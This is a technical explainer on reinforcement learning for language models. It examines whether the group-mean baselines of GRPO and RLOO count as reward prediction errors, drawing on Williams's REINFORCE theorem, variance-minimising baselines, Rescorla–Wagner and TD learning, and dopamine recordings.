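# Are the group-mean advantages of GRPO and RLOO reward prediction errors?

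## What do GRPO and RLOO compute, and what is a reward prediction error?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a language model on its own answers. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a grader scores each answer, and the algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO, which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to learning from human preferences.

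A reward prediction error is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. The idea is older than GRPO and RLOO and comes from the psychology of animal learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) follows it from conditioning experiments through machine learning to recordings from dopamine neurons. The computation in GRPO and RLOO looks similar, since they also subtract something from a reward and learn from the difference. Whether it is the same depends on whether the average reward of a handful of sampled answers counts as an expected reward.

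### Policy, completion, reward and value

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. The model is therefore a policy, written π. A completion, y, is one whole sampled answer to a prompt, x. Its probability, π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. We can treat each token as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state, or treat the whole completion as a single action, with the prompt as the only state. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer the single action because their reward model scores only finished completions.

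The reward r(x, y) may come from a reward model, which is a network trained on people's comparisons of answers, or from a rule that checks whether the final answer is right. The value of a prompt, V(x), is the average reward over all the completions the current policy might produce for it. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, V(x) is the success rate p, the probability that a completion is correct. Computing V(x) exactly is infeasible because there are too many possible completions to score. V(x) also changes whenever training changes the policy.

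The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the value of the state in which the policy took it. When the action is a whole completion and the grader is deterministic, the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x).

Suppose a model samples eight completions of one prompt, and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, but the model's success rate p on the prompt remains unknown, because a model with p = 0.15 or p = 0.4 could easily produce two correct answers out of eight.

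### The REINFORCE update

GRPO and RLOO both descend from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each sampled completion, REINFORCE changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the second factor, the gradient of the log probability, as the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more likely. The first factor, the reward minus a baseline b, determines whether the parameters move along or against that direction, and how far.

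The average reward on a prompt is the sum, over all completions, of π(y | x) times r(x, y). Only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and the logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of r ∇ log π(y | x) over completions drawn from the policy, and a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. No step requires the gradient of the reward, so the grader can be a black box.

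Suppose a grader awards 11 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, every sampled completion gets a strong push upwards, and the small difference between correct and wrong answers is lost in the noise of which completions happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline near 10 removes most of that noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the completion being judged. One simple baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues mention and credit to Williams, is the average of all rewards so far in training. That average ignores how hard the current prompt is.

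### What RLOO and GRPO subtract

RLOO and GRPO build a separate baseline for each prompt from the other answers to it. With G completions in the group and rewards r₁ to r_G, the RLOO advantage of completion i is its reward minus the mean reward of the other G − 1 completions:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

GRPO subtracts the mean of all G rewards, the judged completion included, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

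Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

In the group of eight, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.43. The completions come out as follows.

| Completion | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Reward minus leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | After standard-deviation scaling (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct | 1 | 0.75 | 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 | ≈ 1.73 |
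| Each of the 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29 | ≈ −0.58 |

The two means give almost the same advantages. Lambert shows that the RLOO advantage is G/(G − 1) times the reward minus the group mean, where G is the group size. For a group of eight the factor is 8/7, which turns 0.75 into 0.86 and −0.25 into −0.29. Every completion in the group gets the same factor, so leaving a completion's own reward out of the mean changes the size of the update but not which answers gain. Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger change, because the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt.

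The standard versions of both algorithms give every token of a completion the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a clumsy detour, the detour's tokens receive the same +0.75 as the rest. Shao and colleagues also describe a variant of GRPO that gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step instead of one for the whole answer. In this variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards of the steps that end at or after it. GRPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities and penalizes divergence from a reference model (the KL penalty). These limit how far the policy moves but are not used to compute the advantage.

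In RLOO as Ahmadian and colleagues use it, by contrast, the KL penalty is part of the reward. The mean reward of the other completions therefore estimates the average reward after the penalty, which differs slightly from the average score. Lambert notes that many recent adaptations for reasoning tasks turn the penalty off, and in those the two averages are the same.

The papers explain the subtracted mean rather differently. Ahmadian and colleagues call the leave-one-out mean an unbiased estimate of the prompt's expected return, "akin to a parameter-free value-function", which comes close to calling it a prediction. Shao and colleagues also introduce the group mean as a replacement for a value function, but they add a second reason for using it. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so a score relative to the group suits them. On that account,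 the advantage of 0.75 means that this answer ranked above the others in its group. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, so we can't use it to choose between them.

### The critic that both algorithms do without

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this kind of training before GRPO and RLOO, trains an explicit predictor of reward alongside the policy. This predictor, called the critic, is a second network that takes the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. PPO treats each token as an action and uses the critic's predictions to compute each token's advantage.

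Shao and colleagues had two reasons to drop the critic. First, it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, so it needs about as much memory and computation. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models that PPO must hold at once: the policy, a reference copy, the reward model and the critic. Second, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. GRPO needs more samples instead. Shao and colleagues drew 64 completions for each question and made a single update after each round of sampling, so the policy that generated the group was also the policy being trained.

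PPO can use its critic in two ways. The first is to subtract the critic's prediction from the reward that followed, once the completion has ended. The target is then a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it is based on complete sampled outcomes. The second is to use the critic's prediction at the next token in place of the rest of the completion. This is called bootstrapping, because the critic's own later prediction becomes part of the target for an earlier one. Bootstrapping makes the estimate less noisy, but also biases it if the critic is wrong.

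A parameter λ moves PPO between these extremes, from full bootstrapping at 0 to none at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models based on Llama-7B (a language model from Meta) on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Lower values of λ gave lower reward. They explain that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so noise does less damage than in older applications of reinforcement learning, and reducing it is not worth the added bias. The result concerns learned reward models for chat and may not hold for every task. GRPO and RLOO are entirely Monte Carlo methods, since they average the rewards of finished completions and never use a prediction about an unfinished one.

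### Two forms of the reward prediction error

The simpler form comes from a model of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. On each trial an animal meets one or more cues, such as a light or a tone, and then a reward r, which may be zero. Each cue has a weight, and the predicted reward r̂ is the sum of the weights of the cues present. After the trial, the weight of every cue that was present changes by

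Δw = η (r − r̂)

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the reward prediction error, one number per trial.

The model's best-known success is explaining blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the late 1960s. If a light already predicts food and the experimenter then adds a tone, the animal learns almost nothing about the tone, although the tone and the food occur together every time. The light's weight is about 1, so the prediction is about 1, the error is about 0 and the tone's weight barely changes. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows that the rule is gradient descent on the squared error between reward and prediction, so the error serves to improve the prediction that produced it.

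If juice follows a light on a random quarter of trials, the weight settles around 0.25. The error is then about +0.75 on trials with juice and −0.25 on trials without, matching the unscaled group-relative advantages in the table. The animal learned its 0.25 over earlier trials and carries it into the next one, whereas GRPO computes its 0.25 from the same completions it then evaluates.

The Rescorla–Wagner model has no clock. It treats a trial as one lump, so it cannot represent a prediction that changes halfway through. Nor can it explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a new cue that has only ever preceded an old cue, never the reward itself. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, extends the idea to successive moments. It predicts the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0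 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The TD error at one step is

δ = r + γ V̂(next state) − V̂(present state)

where V̂ is the current prediction of value. The middle term is the bootstrapped one. If γ is 0, it vanishes and the learning rule becomes identical to Rescorla and Wagner's.

Suppose a critic predicts 0.25 at the prompt and 0.60 after the language model has written a promising first step. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the TD error over that step is +0.35, before anything has been graded. If the finished solution earns a reward of 1, the TD error over the rest of it is +0.40. GRPO can't compute an advantage until the end, and it then gives every token in the solution the same one.

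### The dopamine experiments

The term became well known largely through recordings from monkeys' brains. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed experiments that recorded single dopamine neurons in the midbrain while monkeys worked for fruit juice. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired the burst at the light instead, and the juice, now fully predictable, had no effect on firing. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come, more than a second after the light and with no other signal in between. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded neurons responded in these ways.

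The TD error reproduces all three patterns. Before training, V̂ is 0 everywhere, so the juice produces a positive error. After training, the prediction is already high when the juice arrives, so reward and prediction cancel. The light is itself unpredicted and raises the prediction from low to high, so the positive error now occurs at the light. If the juice doesn't come, the prediction is high but the reward is 0, so the error is negative. The Rescorla–Wagner error also explains the responses to the juice and to its absence, but it can't explain a burst at the light because it is computed only once per trial. Neuroscientists nonetheless call both errors reward prediction errors. The review *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* says that the dopamine response fully implements the error term of the Rescorla–Wagner model and closely resembles the TD teaching signal. Dudhabhate and Costa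 report that many laboratories have replicated the central finding, but that other dopamine signals do not fit it.

### Four things to check

Whether a group-relative advantage is a reward prediction error breaks down into four narrower questions.

1. Is the subtracted number an expectation? The 0.25 in the example would have to estimate V(x), the reward the policy earns on this prompt on average, and not merely serve as a convenient midpoint for ranking eight answers.
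2. Must the error be bootstrapped? If only a TD error counts, GRPO and RLOO fail at once. Schultz and colleagues, however, introduce the TD error as a "surrogate" that spares the animal from having to wait for all its future rewards, and GRPO does wait.
3. Must the expectation be stored? Rescorla and Wagner's weights exist before the trial and survive it. The group mean comes into being after the model has finished all eight completions, and the algorithm discards it after the update.
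4. Does scaling change the answer? A correct completion in the example beats the group mean by 0.75, but original GRPO trains on 1.73, a number no longer in units of reward.

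## Where did subtracting an expected reward come from, and must a baseline be a prediction?

In machine learning, subtracting an expected reward goes back at least to Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). Sutton called this reinforcement comparison. The learner estimates the reward it is about to receive, subtracts the estimate from the actual reward, and changes its behaviour in proportion to the difference. According to Weaver and Tao's *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Sutton argued that this should speed up learning on tasks with unbalanced rewards, where even a poor action may earn a large reward. He proposed the average reward as the natural baseline but did not prove that it was the best one.

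Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives a common way of keeping the estimate. After each trial, the estimate r̂ becomes

η r + (1 − η) r̂

where r is the reward just received and η is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.25, η is 0.1 and the next reward is 1, the new estimate is 0.325. The formula equals r̂ + η (r − r̂), which is Rescorla and Wagner's rule for a single cue that appears on every trial. The difference r − r̂ therefore does two jobs: it adjusts the policy, and it corrects the estimate. In reinforcement comparison, then, the baseline is plainly a prediction. The learner stores it, carries it into the next trial and improves it with its own error. Anyone who accepts the Rescorla–Wagner error as a reward prediction error should accept this one too.

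Sutton tested the idea on very small networks, in which a single unit chose between two outputs and received its reward immediately. Williams reports that REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison beat every other algorithm in those studies.

### Williams's theorem

Williams treated reinforcement comparison as one member of a larger class of algorithms called REINFORCE. The name is an acronym for the update described earlier, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is a learning rate α, the offset reinforcement is r − b, and a parameter's eligibility is its component of ∇ log π(y | x). Williams required only that the baseline b be independent of the output y, given the input and the current parameters.

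Under that condition, Williams's Theorem 1 guarantees that the average update has a nonnegative inner product with the gradient of the expected reward. If all parameters share the same α, the average update is exactly α times that gradient, so r − b gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient whatever b is.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose first that b is a fixed number. Averaged over all the completions the policy might produce, subtracting b changes the update by −b times

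Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the same identity as the derivation of REINFORCE, and the last holds because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Pushing every completion up by the same factor has no effect on average, since one completion can gain probability only if others lose it. If b is random, the argument still holds with the average of b in its place, as long as that average is the same whichever completion the policy produced, which is guaranteed when b is independent of the completion.

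The running average meets the condition because it contains only earlier rewards. Williams warns that it must never use the current output or the current reward. GRPO's group mean breaks this rule because it includes the reward of the completion being judged, which makes up one eighth of the mean in a group of eight. The effect is small. Before standard-deviation scaling, GRPO's advantages in such a group are 7/8 of those in RLOO, which leaves that reward out. The average update is therefore 7/8 of the true gradient and has the same direction.

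Williams also proved a version for episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, as when a grader scores only a language model's finished answer. In this version, r − b multiplies the sum of the eligibilities from all the steps. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) shows that the baseline may also vary with the state, provided that it doesn't depend on the action taken there. PPO's critic meets this condition because its prediction at each token depends on the text so far and not on the token about to be drawn.

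Nothing in the proof requires b to resemble a reward. Consider a learner that chooses between two actions, a better one that always earns 1.0 and a worse one that always earns 0.8. It has one parameter, w, and takes the better action with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the logistic function. The eligibility is then 1 − q after the better action and −q after the worse one. At q = 0.5 and with a learning rate of 1, three different baselines give these changes in w:

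| Baseline | Change after the better action | Change after the worse action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 100 | −49.5 | +49.6 | +0.05 |

A positive change makes the better action more likely. The value at q = 0.5 is 0.9, so the baseline in the middle row is a perfect prediction. A baseline of 100 isn't a prediction of anything, and it makes the learner sharply reduce the probability of whichever action it just took. The average change is still the same, as it would be if the baseline were today's temperature.

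So RLOO's unbiased update is not evidence either way about whether the leave-one-out mean is a prediction. Both a prediction, such as Sutton's running average, and an arbitrary constant, such as 100, meet Williams's condition.

### Why the choice still matters

Williams acknowledged that his analysis "offers no basis for choosing among various choices of reinforcement baseline." But experiments had convinced him that a baseline like the one in reinforcement comparison can greatly speed up convergence and sometimes changes what the learner converges to.

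For example, if the two-action learner has a baseline of 0 and both rewards are positive, each action becomes more likely whenever the learner takes it, even the worse one. On average, the updates favour the better action, but an unlucky run of worse actions can bring q so close to 0 that the learner hardly ever tries the better one again. Williams compares a related algorithm to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which sometimes ends at the left barrier even when it is biased towards the right one.

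His second example is a unit that searches for the highest point of a function. It draws trial points from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution's mean and standard deviation. With a running average as the baseline, the mean moves towards points that beat recent results. If the baseline is 0 and no rewards are negative, every point counts as a success. Most points fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and successes there reduce the standard deviation, so it can shrink to 0 before the mean reaches even a local maximum.

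Both failures come from a baseline far below the rewards. Avoiding them doesn't require an accurate prediction. In the two-action case, as Williams points out, any baseline between the two rewards makes every update favour the better action, so 0.81 and 0.99 would both work. We need a stricter criterion to single out one baseline.

### The baseline with the least variance

One such criterion is to choose the baseline that makes the updates vary least from sample to sample. Williams considered it briefly in 1986, and Peter Dayan investigated it more fully in 1990.

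Write g for the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) and |g|² for its squared length. The variance of the update, added up over all parameters, is

E[(r − b)² |g|²] − |E[(r − b) g]|²

where E means the average over completions drawn from the policy. By Theorem 1, the second term is the same for every b. The first is a quadratic in b, and it is smallest where its derivative is 0, that is, where E[(r − b) |g|²] = 0. Solving for b gives

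b* = E[r |g|²] / E[|g|²]

The baseline b* is an average reward that weights each completion by its probability times the squared length of its gradient, rather than by probability alone, as the value V(x) does. A completion that would move the parameters further counts for more, because an error in its baseline adds more noise.

Greensmith and colleagues derive this baseline for a much broader class of problems. They also show that any other baseline b adds E[|g|²] (b − b*)² to the variance, so the extra variance grows with the square of the distance between b and b*. V(x) is therefore the best baseline if and only if reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated.

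Suppose the two-action learner has improved until q = 0.9. Its value is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. The gradient is 0.1 after the better action and −0.9 after the worse one, so the squared lengths are 0.01 and 0.81. Multiplying these by the actions' probabilities gives weights of 0.009 and 0.081. The worse action has nine times the weight of the better one, although the learner takes it only a tenth of the time, and b* is 0.82.

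| Baseline | Change after the better action | Change after the worse action | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | −0.72 | +0.018 | 0.246 |
| 0.98 (the value) | +0.002 | +0.162 | +0.018 | 0.048 |
| 0.82 (b*) | +0.018 | +0.018 | +0.018 | 0 |

Subtracting the value removes most of the noise, but subtracting b* = 0.82 removes all of it. For two actions, Dayan's formula multiplies the probability of each action by the reward of the other: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.82. This is the average reward of a learner with the opposite preferences. At q = 0.5 the learner prefers neither action, so b* equals the value, which is why subtracting the value removed all the noise in the earlier table. As the learner improves further, its value rises towards 1.0 while b* falls towards 0.8.

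A baseline of 0.82 would be a poor prediction of the reward. The learner earns 1.0 nine times out of ten, and its reward exceeds 0.82 by an average of 0.16 for as long as the policy stays the same. With a correct expectation, the average difference would be 0. A Rescorla–Wagner learner would treat the 0.16 as an error and raise its estimate until it reached 0.98, which would make the policy updates noisier. In this example, the baseline that best predicts reward is different from the one that best reduces noise in the gradient.

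The baseline b* can also differ from the value when all the completions are for one prompt. Suppose the success rate, and therefore the value, is 0.25. If the gradients of wrong completions have twice the squared length of those of correct ones, b* is 0.25/(0.25 + 1.5), or about 0.14. If the gradients of correct completions have twice the squared length instead, b* is 0.4.

It is less clear how much b* helps in practice. Williams writes that Dayan's simulations suggest slightly faster convergence with b* than with the mean reward, but that a more convincing advantage "remains to be demonstrated". Weaver and Tao say without qualification that Dayan's baseline did better. Williams also notes that b* is harder to estimate well than the mean. For a language model, estimating b* requires the norm of each completion's gradient, whereas the mean requires only the rewards the grader has already supplied.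 RLOO and GRPO can therefore have good practical reasons to subtract a mean even where another baseline would reduce noise more.

### Is the average reward ever the best baseline?

Weaver and Tao proved that the average reward can be the baseline with the least variance, in a rather different setting. Their learner acts indefinitely and tries to maximize its average reward per step. Each action receives credit for all the rewards that follow, discounted by a factor γ per step, and the algorithm subtracts the same constant from every reward. As the run grows longer and γ approaches 1, the constant that minimizes variance approaches the long-run average reward.

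This is because each action gets credit for many rewards. With γ at 0.99, the discount weights add up to 100, so an action is credited with the equivalent of about a hundred later rewards. In a system whose state soon stops depending on where it started, most of these rewards arrive after the action's influence has faded, and their average doesn't depend on what the learner did. The correlation between reward and gradient length, which pulled b* away from the value in the two-action example, affects only the first few of them, whereas even a small gap between the constant and the average reward recurs on every step and adds up.

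Weaver and Tao checked this on a three-state system. They tried constants from 0 to 1.4 times the average reward and computed 300 gradient estimates for each combination of constant and discount factor γ. The best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average at γ = 0.99. For a single step with two actions and γ = 0, their condition for the best baseline reduced to Dayan's formula.

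Greensmith and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the popular average-reward baseline can be suboptimal. They subtract their baseline once, from the whole discounted sum of later rewards. They show that the mean of that sum is a good choice if the sum is nearly independent of the squared gradient length, which isn't guaranteed. In an earlier conference version of the paper, they compared baselines on a three-state problem with known exact values. Subtracting the expected value gave better gradient estimates than subtracting nothing, and the minimum-variance baseline improved on both. A single optimal constant did about as well as a baseline tailored to each state.

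The two results are compatible. As γ approaches 1, the sum of later rewards grows without limit, while the gap between its mean and the best baseline stays roughly the same size. Weaver and Tao's theorem concerns the gap per step, which becomes negligible over many steps, whereas Greensmith and colleagues measure the gap for the whole sum, where it remains. A completion that receives one grade has no later rewards over which to spread the gap, so it resembles Dayan's problem more than Weaver and Tao's. Their theorem therefore can't be used to show that the group mean is the best baseline for a language model.

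Greensmith and colleagues also explain baselines without relying on prediction, by treating them as control variates. A control variate is an old statistical tool for estimating the average of a noisy quantity. It is a second quantity whose average is already known and which fluctuates along with the first, so subtracting it cancels the noise they share. In REINFORCE the noisy quantity is r g, the control variate is b g, and the proof above shows that the average of b g is 0. On this account, a baseline is good to the extent that it cancels noise, and an accurate forecast of the reward is one choice that tends to cancel a lot of it.

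They extend the point to critics, which are meant to predict value. Suppose every state has the same value c, so no action is better than any other and the true gradient is 0. Suppose also that the algorithm uses the critic's value for the next state in place of the rewards that follow. A perfectly accurate critic then produces updates of c g, which average 0 but vary from sample to sample. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere is wrong by c in every state, yet it gives the exact gradient every time. The example is contrived, but it rules out the claim that a better prediction always produces a better policy update.

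### From running averages to several samples per prompt

Sutton's running average has a weakness when inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose a language model has recently averaged a reward of 0.6 and is given the prompt from the group of eight. With 0.6 as the baseline, each correct completion gets an advantage of +0.4 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If the model nearly always succeeds on the next prompt, almost every completion gets +0.4, including those that are no better than usual for that prompt. The updates remain unbiased by Williams's theorem, but much of their variation comes from the order in which the prompts arrived.

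Williams already allowed the estimate to depend on the input, and one way to get such an estimate is to learn it. The web page *ARC* describes associative reinforcement comparison, in which one network learns the value of each situation while another learns the policy. PPO divides learning between a critic and a policy in the same way, on a far larger scale.

The other way is to sample the same input several times and let the samples serve as baselines for each other. This idea developed largely outside the training of language models. Tim Salimans and David Knowles (2014) used an early form of it in variational inference, which fits a simple probability distribution to a complicated one. Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende (2016) drew several samples of a model's hidden variables for each data point and built each sample's baseline from the others, so that they had no separate baseline network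 to train. Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling (2019) applied the plain leave-one-out mean to REINFORCE, in a paper with the title *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*

The leave-one-out mean satisfies Williams's condition for a different reason from the running average. The running average is independent of the current output because it includes only past rewards. The leave-one-out mean uses only rewards from the current step, but once the prompt and the parameters are fixed, the policy draws each completion independently, so the rewards of seven completions carry no information about the eighth. In the group of eight, RLOO subtracts 1/7 from the reward of each correct completion and 2/7 from that of each wrong one. The prompt therefore has two baselines in the same training step, although it has only one expected reward under any one policy.

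## Is the group mean an estimate of the prompt's value?

In the group of eight, RLOO subtracts 1/7 or 2/7 and GRPO subtracts 1/4, although the prompt has only one value, V(x). These numbers can differ because each is an estimate of V(x) from a small sample.

The policy draws the completions independently, so each reward has expected value V(x), the prompt's value. GRPO's mean of all G rewards and RLOO's mean of the other G − 1 are therefore both unbiased Monte Carlo estimates of V(x). The value they estimate is that of the policy that generated the completions. If the software samples at a lower temperature than the training formula assumes, the means estimate the value of the lower-temperature policy.

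Ahmadian and colleagues call the leave-one-out mean "akin to a parameter-free value-function" and add that RLOO estimates it anew at each training step. *CoRPO* (2025) criticizes GRPO's choice of baseline but still describes the group mean as an estimator of the true expected reward.

Being unbiased doesn't make an estimate accurate. In a group of two, the leave-one-out mean is simply the other completion's reward, so it is always 0 or 1 and never close to 0.25. The usual measure of accuracy is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of rewards in the average. At p = 0.25 it comes to:

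| Group size G | Standard error of the group mean | Standard error of the leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When p = 0.25, the typical error with eight completions is more than half of the value. A model with p = 0.25 gets exactly two of eight right 31% of the time, compared with 24% for a model with p = 0.15 and 21% for one with p = 0.4. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. With 64 completions, the number used for DeepSeekMath, the error falls to about 0.05.

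An error in the group mean shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount. Suppose the true success rate in the running example is 0.4. The true advantages are then +0.6 for a correct completion and −0.4 for a wrong one, so GRPO's +0.75 and −0.25 are both too high by 0.15. The true advantages of the eight completions add up to −1.2, because the group did worse than the policy usually does. GRPO's advantages always add up to 0, so they can show how completions compare within the group but not how the group compares with the policy's usual performance.

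### Leaving out the judged completion

Write m for the group mean and mᵢ for the mean that leaves out completion i. The other G − 1 rewards add up to G m − rᵢ, so the RLOO advantage is

rᵢ − mᵢ = rᵢ − (G m − rᵢ)/(G − 1) = G/(G − 1) × (rᵢ − m)

For a group of eight, this is the factor of 8/7 that separates the two sets of advantages in the running example.

GRPO's mean breaks Williams's condition that the baseline be independent of the completion. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares it to an exam: "You are graded on a curve that includes your own score." In a group of eight with p = 0.25, the group mean averages 1/8 + 7/8 × 0.25 = 0.34 when the judged completion is correct and 0.22 when it is wrong. The leave-one-out mean averages 0.25 in both cases. It is therefore an unbiased estimate of the reward that doesn't use the outcome, which is closer to what we ordinarily mean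 by an expectation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes RLOO's advantage estimate as unbiased. GRPO's unscaled estimate averages 7/8 of the true advantage.

The average gradient shrinks by the same factor. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for writing GPU code, attributes this shrinkage to including the judged completion's own reward in the mean. That reward contributes rᵢ/G to the mean, which cancels 1/G of the true gradient.

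If all groups have the same size, a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the smaller gradient. When group sizes vary, a group of 4 loses a quarter of its gradient and a group of 16 loses a sixteenth, so small groups get too little weight. GRPO's separate KL penalty doesn't shrink, so switching to the leave-one-out mean slightly raises the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. These effects are small, and *What Broke & Why* tells practitioners to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind."

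### What it costs not to know the true value

A baseline with a typical error of 0.15 is an imprecise substitute for V(x). *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) works out how much worse it is by comparing GRPO with an "oracle" algorithm that subtracts the exact V(x). Nobody can run the oracle in practice because V(x) is unknown.

Their analysis uses the leave-one-out mean and begins by rewriting the update as an average over all pairs of completions in the group. The pair i and j contributes

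½ (rᵢ − rⱼ) (∇ log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ | x))

A pair of completions with different rewards raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, while a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. In the group of eight, 12 of the 28 pairs contain one correct and one wrong completion, and those 12 reproduce RLOO's update exactly. Statisticians call this kind of average over pairs a U-statistic.

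Although this formula contains no mean, Zhou and colleagues relate it to the prompt's value by fixing one completion and averaging over all the partners that the policy might have drawn for it. The result is the oracle's update, (r − V(x)) ∇ log π(y | x), apart from a constant factor and a term that is the same for every completion. On average, comparing an answer with random peers is therefore the same as comparing it with the prompt's value, so describing the algorithm as ranking answers is compatible with describing it as estimating that value.

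GRPO and the oracle differ in the noise of their gradient estimates. Zhou and colleagues measure this noise by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. For a single prompt, the oracle's error shrinks in proportion to 1/G. GRPO has the same error plus an extra term that shrinks in proportion to 1/G². Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) find in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that the extra term is exactly proportional to 1/(G(G − 1)).

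The extra error is about 1/(G − 1) of the oracle's error if rewards are 0 or 1, the length of a completion's gradient is unrelated to its reward, and the true gradient is small compared with the noise. That is 14% for a group of eight and 1.6% for a group of 64. Zhou and colleagues consider it negligible at 64. Even at eight, an estimate that is often wrong by half the prompt's value makes the gradient only slightly noisier, because the estimate's errors multiply gradients that average 0.

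Zhou and colleagues also conclude that, for large groups, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt does better than GRPO's. This conclusion also assumes that reward and squared gradient length are uncorrelated, which is the condition under which V(x) is the best baseline. They justify this assumption by the practical success of PPO and similar algorithms, but that evidence is indirect, because an algorithm can succeed with a baseline that is good but not the best.

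A larger group always gives a better estimate of V(x), but not always a better gradient. With a fixed number of completions per step, a larger group size G means fewer prompts, and the noise from the choice of prompts grows in proportion to G. Gong and colleagues show that the gradient's error is smallest when G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁), where c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts and c₃ measures the extra error from not knowing V(x).

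### Groups in which every reward is the same

One paper's title flatly says that the estimate is biased. Its theorem is narrower than that. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, agree that the mean of a freshly sampled group is unbiased. What they study are the groups that affect training. If all eight completions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy. Among the remaining groups, which contain both correct and wrong completions, the average group mean is

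(p − pᴳ) / (1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ)

The denominator is the probability that a group is mixed. The numerator is the overall average p minus the contribution from all-correct groups, which have a mean of 1 and occur with probability pᴳ. All-wrong groups have a mean of 0, so they contribute nothing to p.

For a hard prompt with p = 0.05 and a group size of 8, all eight completions are wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so only about a third of the groups are mixed. The mean of these mixed groups averages 0.05/0.337, or about 0.15, which is about three times the prompt's value. Each mixed group overstates the value, because at least one of its eight completions is correct and its mean is therefore at least 1/8. For an easy prompt with p = 0.95, mixed groups understate the value by the same amount on average.

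| Success rate p | Share of groups that are mixed, G = 8 | Average mean of mixed groups, G = 8 | Average mean of mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 0.851 | 0.948 |

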